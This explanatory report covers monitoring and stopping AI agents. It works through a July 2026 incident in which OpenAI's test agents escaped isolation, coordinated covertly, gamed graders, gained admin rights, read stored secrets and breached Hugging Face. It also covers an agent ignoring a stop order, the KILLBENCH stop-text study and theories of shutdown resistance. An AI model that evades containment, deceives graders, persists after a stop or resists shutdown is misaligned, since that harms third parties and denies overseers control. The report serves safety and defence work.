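After the agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed their recorded behaviour through its current monitor. It claims that the monitor would have paged the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

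The claim is plausible. The models wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated graders, so a monitor that read their reasoning had plenty of evidence to detect. A real case in September also supports the claim. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The 30-hour margin also leaves room for delay. Even if the July alert had come a day later than in the replay, staff would have had about six hours to act.

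But Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had studied the incident closely and improved its ability to find the same kinds of behaviour, so the July recordings are an easy test for the new monitor. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, since a monitor that flagged every session would have caught the July agents too.

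The replay also does not show what people would have done with the alert. OpenAI's security tool had raised a real alert two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue. Even a prompt response can fail at the next step. In the September case, the automatic mechanism for stopping the training run failed, and engineers had to stop it by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune.

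### How dependable is written reasoning?

OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. The company tests monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

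The July incident is good evidence that written reasoning was still useful for detecting misbehaviour in mid-2026. The agents explicitly described their deception attempts, even though they had not been told to confess. OpenAI also found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the records its monitors read.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also shows that reassuring text can be misleading. In its experiments, several models refused a malicious request in writing, then began to investigate the target or carry out the request in later steps. They had usually recognised that the request was unsafe, but the surrounding program let them continue after they refused. A monitor that took the refusal as a sign of safety would have missed what followed. A company could instead use the refusal as a tripwire that ends the task.

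According to Diario TI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all regard written reasoning as a fragile signal. For example, if a company penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model could learn to write more innocent reasoning without behaving any better, and the monitor would lose its best evidence. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data.

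If agents' written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. For example, a login with a decoy password sets off the alarm whatever the agent wrote beforehand.

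## The places where a running AI agent can be stopped

After an alarm goes off, a person or an automated system has to interrupt the agent's activity at a stop point. An agent's actions usually pass through several machines owned by different companies, so there are several possible stop points, and using any one of them leaves something running.

### From the model to the mailbox

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers, and the agent decides to offer one of them a refund. The model runs on another company's servers. So far the model has only produced a short text request that names a tool, in this case "send email", along with an address and a message.

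The shop's program reads the request and checks whether the agent may use the tool. It then adds the digital key for the shop's email account and passes the request to the email service. The service checks the key, puts the message in a queue and delivers it a little later. The program reports the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

The shop can stop the email on its own until the email service accepts the request. After that, only the service can stop it, and nobody can once it reaches the customer.

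### What each cut leaves running

Perez lists six places where an agent can be stopped: the model, the interfaces the agent's program uses to reach tools, the server running that program, the servers running the model, the hardware beneath them, and the power supply. Cutting the power is drastic and may destroy the logs of what the agent did.

Suppose the shop's agent misreads a policy and starts offering every customer a full refund. By the time staff notice, it has sent 300 emails. The email service has accepted another 40 but not yet delivered them, and the agent has scheduled a job on the program's server to send 600 more at midnight.

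| Stop point | What the cut stops | What it leaves running | Emails that still go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: its provider stops answering this agent | New decisions by the agent | The program, its scheduled jobs and the requests it has already sent | 640 |
| The interface: the email service rejects the agent's key | Further use of the email account | The agent and its other tools | 40 |
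| The server running the program | The program and the jobs scheduled there | The model, for its other users, and any work the agent started elsewhere | 40 |
| The servers running the model | The model, for everyone who depends on those servers | The program, its scheduled jobs and the requests it has already sent | 640 |

Turning off the model here prevents none of the remaining emails, because the agent has already made its decisions. Some programs also switch to another company's model when the usual one stops responding.

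Rejecting the key is more precise, and it blocks the midnight job too. But the agent is still running and has its task. Perez warns that a program that loses one tool may try again, use a different tool or find another channel. The shop's agent might start sending text messages. This wouldn't have to be resistance, since people value agents partly for finding another way when something fails.

Shutting down the server an agent runs on stops the agent's program, but a job scheduled for midnight may still run once someone turns the server back on, and the agent may have started work on other machines.

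Cutting off access at the model provider can affect many people who have nothing to do with the problem. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The shop therefore needs to intervene in more than one place. It should first have the email key revoked, because that ends the harm fastest, then stop the program, and then ask the email service to delete the 40 queued messages. Someone still has to write to the 300 customers.

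### Measures short of a full stop

A full stop is disruptive when the alarm is false, so operators need milder measures when the evidence is weak. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on controlling agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and work out what could go wrong.

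The mildest measures are caps on actions and spending. A token bucket can hold an agent to 10 emails a minute, and a prepaid card can limit its spending to $50. The card is safer than a limit written into the agent's program, because it still works when the program is faulty. Copies of the agent that share the card also share the limit.

In read-only mode, an agent can look at files and records but not change them. The safest way to enforce this is to replace the agent's key with one that doesn't permit changes. But read-only mode doesn't prevent leaks. An agent that can read a customer list and open web pages can put a customer's name into the address of a page it requests, which sends the name to whoever runs that site.

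An operator can also require a person's approval. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the levels of autonomy in the NCSC's advice: some agents only suggest actions, some act with a person approving each step, and some act alone. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all takes more than three hours. If only 20 of those actions pay money, delete data or contact outsiders, approving just those takes ten minutes. The approver is also more likely to read 20 requests than 400. An approver who sees too many may click through them, as the Citigroup trader did when dismissing 646 warnings with one click.

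Harsher measures are necessary when an agent is already doing harm. Revoking the agent's credentials cuts it off from every service that accepts them, but staff can easily miss one of them. The NCSC's list includes the keys that programs use to call services, the keys for logging in to servers, permissions granted through other accounts, and sessions that are already logged in. Changing a password may leave an open session working. This is one reason the NCSC recommends short-lived credentials. If every credential expires after 15 minutes and the agent can't renew it, one that staff miss works for at most another 15 minutes.

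DIGIT reports that the NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of human users. If an agent uses an employee's account, staff can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee, so they may hesitate to do it. They also can't tell from the logs which of the two acted.

Blocking the network goes further because it cuts the agent off from all outside services at once, including the model if that runs elsewhere. In the refund example, it would also stop the midnight job and the text messages, but not the 40 emails already in the queue. The NCSC recommends running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach and blocks network connections by default where possible. Organisations should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model immediately.

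A network block does not stop harm inside the sandbox, such as a program already deleting local files. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in these controls, so it advises several layers of isolation and regular checks that the layers still work.

Terminating the process ends the agent's program, but other programs it started can keep running, and many servers have a supervisor that automatically restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. To stop the agent fully, the operator has to disable the supervisor and end the whole group of programs together.

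None of these measures restores what the agent has already deleted. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, written for accountants, recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach, and treats a kill switch as a last resort. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks, which also limits the damage if they are stopped too late.

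The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at any moment, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Practising is the only reliable way to find out whether they can. Staff could start an agent on a harmless task, order a stop without warning, and measure the time until the last action ends, including any work the agent has handed to others.

Companies that sell software for agents claim to provide these controls already. Harshil Parikh of the security firm Checkmarx told Professional Security that his company had been building agents with sandboxes, expiring credentials and detailed logs "for a while now". Outsiders can seldom check such claims. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents, which found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and that developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. A buyer should ask a vendor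 which stop points its kill switch covers, how long it takes to work and what keeps running afterwards.

### When the stop is only a request

Users often try to stop an agent by telling it to stop, but this can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described one such failure on X. She was using OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, to sort her email, and had told the agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her email anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program by hand.

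Yue said her inbox was too large for the model to handle at once, so the program condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval. That instruction existed only as text for the model to read. If the agent's key to the email account had been read-only, the agent could not have changed anything in it, even without the instruction.

An agent can also be too obedient. The agent mentioned earlier that shut itself down for a stranger was part of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues that included agents on a public messaging platform. Perez adds that the agent mistook the stranger for its owner mainly because of his display name and tone, and checked nothing else. Agents in the study carried out consequential tasks for strangers as readily as for their owners.

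Yue's agent ignored her genuine order, while the other agent obeyed the stranger's false one. A dependable stop therefore needs a control outside the agent, where the agent can't alter, disable or get round it. Whoever gives the order must also prove their identity to that control, for example by logging in, rather than persuade the agent.

Telling the agent to stop can still be a useful first step, since it's quick and often works. But the operator should be ready to cut the agent off if it doesn't stop within a few seconds. The NCSC similarly warns organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or the software around it.

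If stopping an agent requires proof of identity, the person who notices the problem may be unable to stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The oven should have a stop button that anyone can press, as an escalator does.

Who should be able to give a command depends on how much harm it could do if the order is false. A false pause usually does little harm, so many people can be allowed to pause an agent. Deleting files or handing over administrative privileges on a false order is far more harmful, so those commands should always require proof that the order is genuine. The stranger in *Agents of Chaos* did most of his damage with those commands. If he had only been able to pause the agent, its owner could have restarted it.

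The NCSC advised organisations in May to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Stopping someone else's agent with text

The operator of a website under attack from someone else's agent controls none of the agent's stop points. The operator can block the agent's traffic, if they can recognise it, or change what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could make a harmful agent stop.

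Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal details, writing divisive posts and scanning a site for security weaknesses. The researchers worded them using ten known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Agents then tried to carry them out on seven test websites. The second page each agent opened contained one of four stop texts:

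- a handwritten command to stop
- a legal notice citing laws against computer misuse
- a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make a model refuse
- AutoGuard, a passage hidden in the page's code that tries to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate

To produce AutoGuard, one AI model wrote candidate passages, and an algorithm chose the one that worked best across several other models. None of those models was in the final test, which used GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. Some of the tested agents could also process images, and some had instructions to ignore any stop signal on a web page.

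Models sometimes refuse a harmful request before they reach the stop text, so the researchers excluded those runs from their main measure. If 40 of 100 runs end in an early refusal and 30 of the other 60 halt as soon as the agent sees the text, the success rate is 50%. The researchers also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents based on GPT-5.2, to see whether the texts would stop those too.

| Stop text | Harmful runs halted, average | Harmless tasks completed |
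|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of harmful runs by Grok-4.3 agents that could see images. Across all four texts, the average was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. Someone deliberately building a harmful agent can tell it in advance to ignore stop signals, which takes a minute. That instruction cut AutoGuard's success rate to 16.4% and the command's to 7.7%.

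Once a model's safety training was removed, the legal notice halted only 0.2% of runs, but AutoGuard still halted 39% and the command 36%. The notice probably works only on models trained to respect the law.

The harm to ordinary users is the bigger problem. If 1,000 agents based on GPT-5.2 visited a website and 10 of them were harmful, then at the study's rates AutoGuard would immediately halt about 5 of the harmful ones. It would also make about 560 harmless tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where serious harm is likely, such as on payment pages and account settings. This would spare agents that never visit those pages, but not a customer's agent that is trying to pay.

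The study probably overstates how often the texts would work in practice, because the researchers made sure the text reached every agent that got that far. A real agent might never open the page, or its program might cut the text out. The researchers also ran each combination only once and counted halts rather than harm prevented.

A stop text fails both requirements above. The agent can ignore it, and anyone who can add text to a page can use it, including a rival who wants to keep customers' agents away from a shop. It also works the same way as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to take over someone's agent. Developers are trying to make agents ignore such instructions, and the more they succeed, the less effective a stop text will be.

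### Halts for markets of agents

The operator of a market where agents trade with one another would be better placed to stop them, because every trade has to pass through the market. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes tiered measures that would act there, from higher transaction costs for the fastest agents to a pause on non-essential activity. Nobody has tested these measures in a working market of agents.

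The first tier would probably work on agents that respond to costs. Suppose an agent earns one cent per trade and makes 100 trades a second. If the market charges two cents for every trade beyond the tenth in a second, the agent loses a cent on each of the other 90 and has a reason to slow down. A broken agent may not respond. Knight Capital's router kept trading while it was losing about $10 million a minute, so a higher fee would only have increased its losses. The market also needs a hard cap that doesn't depend on how the agent responds.

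An agent could avoid both the fee and the cap by trading under ten names at 10 trades a second each. To prevent this, the market would have to link every agent to an owner and apply the limits to all of that owner's agents together.

A pause on non-essential activity requires someone to decide beforehand what is essential. That would presumably include food deliveries to a hospital but not speculation in computing time, though owners would have an incentive to label their agents' trades as essential. Agents that expect a pause might also hurry to trade before it begins, as the theory of the magnet effect predicts for shares. Researchers could test for this cheaply in a simulated market, provided that its agents know the limits and can profit from evading them.

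## How OpenAI's agents were stopped in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop hundreds of AI agents that were working together without permission. This took several stops over more than three weeks, partly because the first one seemed to have worked.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them, many with tasks that were probably impossible, exchanged messages through Artifactory, a shared server meant only to supply software packages. Some used the same server to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied private data and code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal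 the test answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through its records. All times below are in UTC.

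### The first stop lasted two days

Staff first stopped the agents after a server failure. The agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory on 26 June, and by late on 4 July they were using the server so heavily that it failed. While restoring it, staff found an unauthorised account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement server running by 01:16 the next morning.

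Replacing the server took less than five and a half hours. OpenAI removed the password that all the agents had shared and blocked the paths they had used to become administrators. The new server started empty, which erased the agents' messages. At 12:56 on 6 July, some agents were still trying to get out, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed.

OpenAI let its hacking tests resume on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents reached a public website through another weakness. Many tests were paused for part of those 47 hours, so that figure overstates how long the repair held. The first agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before the escape.

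OpenAI had treated the problem as a faulty server, so it repaired the faults it knew about. By the afternoon of 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names. The main model involved had been in training while the old message board was in use, and wiping a server does not remove what a model has learned. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were. But according to Axios, an internal team had watched an agent use the message board in May.

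### Hugging Face locks the agents out

At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early morning, all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents killed them, because the agents had not discussed a time when many of them would run out of budget. They don't know what it was, and OpenAI's timeline of the incident doesn't mention it.

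Whatever the cause, the effect was much like that of a kill switch aimed at the leaders, and it was limited. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July, when the attack ended at 14:14. The hourly rate fell from about 320 to 160, then to 80. Some of the decline was probably because the attack was finding nothing useful about the scoring. The remaining agents were still dangerous. Late on 12 July they joined Hugging Face's private network, and two hours later they were copying its source code.

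Hugging Face stopped the agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were or which model ran them. It could do this because it controlled the credentials and servers that the attack depended on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI model that sorts the company's security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. Staff closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also asked Modal, a cloud company, to cut off the agents' access to a customer's program, which the agents had hijacked as a base.

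Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, while OpenAI places the breach between 11 and 13 July. Both can be right, because Hugging Face worked partly from records in the hijacked program, so its count starts at 02:28 on 9 July and includes days of preparation. The agents first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, 57 hours and 36 minutes before the last recorded action. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's own figure of roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits this interval.

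It is less clear how much of that time detection took. The breach began on a Saturday, and the disclosure, published the following Thursday, says only that the company detected it "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost time over the weekend.

A false trip also hindered the investigation. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face gave commercial AI models a log of more than 17,000 actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. Anyone who may have to investigate an AI attack should have such a model ready.

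The agents kept running at OpenAI after the lockout. One of them got an error message, concluded that Hugging Face's service was probably overloaded, and planned to wait until it recovered.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

On the morning of 13 July, hours before the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents again made themselves administrators of Artifactory, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

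The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after" investigating the alert, but its own timeline puts the first stops at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm. The agents did a lot in that time:

- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm.
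- At 15:59 they broke out of their closed environment and took over the machine underneath it.
- At 16:48 they created another administrator account.

OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but with a few more hours they might have been able to interfere with its alarms. Under its new alarm procedure, the company aims to pause tests within an hour. If staff had paused these tests that quickly, the agents would not have had time to read the secrets.

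Early on 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They deleted the account from the previous afternoon at 00:55, more than seven hours after the first tests stopped. During the day OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut off the affected research environment's outbound network access and its access to Artifactory.

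OpenAI staff also found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI learned of its part in the attack when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. OpenAI was more cautious in its later report, writing that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials, which made a link possible, and that the address of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence then strengthened the case.

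The dates for shutting down the models are hard to reconcile. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, but OpenAI says it stopped training and running the main model and models derived from it on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. Staff may have missed it because it had little traffic.

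| Stage | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the agents' administrator rights | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| OpenAI replaces the server | 5 July, 19:50 | 6 July, 01:16 | 5 h 26 min |
| Hugging Face ends the breach | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI gets an alert after the second escape | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
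| The companies connect the two halves | 13 July | 20 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI stops the main model | 19 July | 25 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI stops the last known checkpoint | 19 July | 29 July | 10 days |

The alert came after 98% of the time between the second escape and the first stops on 19 July had passed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) focuses on OpenAI's failure to notice the breach for a week. A faster kill switch would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attackers had been locked out for six days by then. It would have mattered to OpenAI, because the agents read its secrets between the alert and the first stops.

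### Why one stop was not enough

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and they could easily replace one another. When one found a working password, it posted it for the rest. Work also continued after the agent that began it had stopped. The agent that founded the main message board gave its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to hand out hundreds of assignments, so stopping only the founder would have achieved very little.

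The agents also left behind programs that could run without them. On Hugging Face's servers, a script fetched new commands from a public page every five seconds. It would have kept doing so even if OpenAI had shut down every agent, and anyone able to write to that page could have supplied the commands. At OpenAI, some agents set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished.

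Material left over from the attack also helped agents that had played no part in it. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material and code from the break-in in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to forge their own administrator credentials. OpenAI had to cut off the server and rebuild the systems around it, because the agents could replace any deleted accounts.

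Shutting down one model would not have stopped all the agents either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and that nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Only a few employees used the research model, so withdrawing it caused relatively little disruption. Withdrawing Sol would have cut off paying customers, whose version runs with safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test. OpenAI instead stopped the Sol agents by ending the test, which was much less disruptive.

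Hugging Face could see the attack but not the agents behind it, which were running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not connect the attack to the agents. If someone had recognised the address of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence that day, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents took over its own systems. Hugging Face has not said when it first noticed the address, so this may not have been possible.

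OpenAI would probably have prevented the breach if it had kept all outside access closed on 5 July, as it did on 20 July. The agents in these tests, whatever model they ran on, had to send their traffic out through a few shared services, mainly Artifactory. With outside access closed, they could have gone on cheating and exchanging messages, but they could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers would have had to wait for their software packages or copy approved ones in by hand. That is a small inconvenience after finding that agents had taken over a server, though OpenAI's staff did not yet know how many agents were involved.

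### When people regained control

The agents resumed their activity within two days of the stop on 5 and 6 July, so the stop failed one of the three tests for restored control. Hugging Face regained control of its servers with the lockout on 13 July, but the agents were still running at OpenAI, where they had just gained administrator access.

The activity had probably ended by the end of 20 July. OpenAI had blocked the test, closed the known routes out and removed the accounts it had found. But it could not yet be confident that the activity would not resume, because versions of the main model were still running elsewhere in the company. The shutdown on 29 July removed the last version OpenAI knew of, and the company regained control over what ran on its machines.

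Hugging Face never regained full control of the data the agents had copied. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data on public pages, some of it encrypted. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but neither company can be certain that nobody else copied the data. A private user of Hugging Face also lost a 731-megabyte file, which stopping the agents at either company could not restore.

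The evidence that OpenAI regained control of its agents is weaker than the evidence about the attack. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July and left out OpenAI's response, so the later dates and counts come from OpenAI. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it hired them.

### The shutdown tools OpenAI promised

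On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. With such a tool on 19 July, staff could have ended every ExploitGym run with one command. It would have done less to shorten the five and a half hours before the first stops, which staff presumably spent working out what the alert meant.

Selecting evaluations by label can miss work that agents start without a label. The agents had created the six workloads that responders ended on 20 July, and a command to stop all ExploitGym runs might have missed them. It would have missed the script on Hugging Face's servers. A command to stop every copy of a model also requires a complete list of copies, and OpenAI's staff overlooked one copy for six days after reporting that they had shut down the whole family.

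The agents must also be unable to tamper with the shutdown tool. On 19 July they had administrator rights over the group of machines that ran Artifactory, so they could have disabled a shutdown tool running there. OpenAI would have to run it on separate machines, with credentials that nothing in the research environment can read. The company could then test it by giving one team's harmless agents administrator rights and seeing whether another team can still stop them.

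On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. A person was reviewing the case within 18 minutes, whereas the July alert had taken 11.5 days, but the automatic stop failed. It is unclear whether that stop was one of the tools OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had described those as tools for halting evaluations, so even if they were finished, they may not have covered a training run.

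## AI systems that respond to their own off switch

When an AI system knows about its off switch, can interfere with it, and acts as if it wants to achieve some goal, whether it stops depends on that goal as well as on what people want. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such a system with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them anyway, so people alone decide whether it stops.

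### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off, it can't fetch any, so blocking the switch improves its chances of success. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reasoning applies to almost any goal and doesn't require the robot to fear death. Traders who sell early because they expect a trading halt are also responding to a stop before it happens.

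But a system may have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on may help with one goal and damage another, such as respecting people's wishes. If the robot gives much more weight to obedience than to coffee, it will let people switch it off. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect resistance, but its strength depends on how the system weighs its goals, which is very hard to find out for today's models.

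### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U exactly, but its goal is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off.

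If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. If it waits, a person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse, because the person blocks only bad actions. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

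For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person prevents the loss.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e,

which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

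People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10, the person wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one 12%. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still prefers it.

The result depends on the robot being unsure whether its action is good. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.99, waiting for the person beats acting only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Acting without waiting may be right for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. It is dangerous if the robot is confident but wrong, because people need to be able to stop it in that case.

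An off switch also works only if people use it. Conitzer (2026) warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may find it hard to judge whether to shut down an AI system, and may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful.

### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

A system can also learn by trial and error to avoid being stopped, without reasoning about its switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the robot earns nothing because a person shuts it down and brings it inside. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

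Their solution is for the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. One common method, Q-learning, already works this way. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and updates the estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The "max" selects the best next action a′, even if a person has just forced the robot to do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took.

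Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and the forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 9 whether or not the person intervenes. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 0 when the person intervenes and towards 9 otherwise, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions, and that Sarsa does too with a simple change.

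The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the robot keeps trying every action in all of them, and that the designers chose the right rewards. The second assumption means that people can't interrupt the robot every time while it is still learning. Even if all three hold, the robot keeps going out in the rain and earns 0.5 when it could have earned 0.6 indoors.

A more serious objection is that today's AI agents can learn about off switches without being interrupted. The language models they run on were trained on text about off switches, and can work out during a task that being shut down would prevent them from finishing it. A learning rule that ignores past interruptions doesn't remove that knowledge.

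### Thornley's theorems

Thornley wants a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to combine:

- **First Theorem:** An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to bring that about.
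- **Second Theorem:** Agents that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- **Third Theorem:** Patient agents will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will pay.

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of value if it keeps running and none if it is shut down. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the off switch, and interfering with the switch would reduce this to 10%. Interfering therefore raises the expected value from 70 to 90, a gain of 20. If the gain comes ten steps later and the agent values each step 10% less than the one before, it will give up as much as 7 units now to interfere. If it discounts by only 1% a step, it will give up as much as 18. More patient agents therefore have more reason to interfere, which is a problem for developers because they need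 patient agents for long projects.

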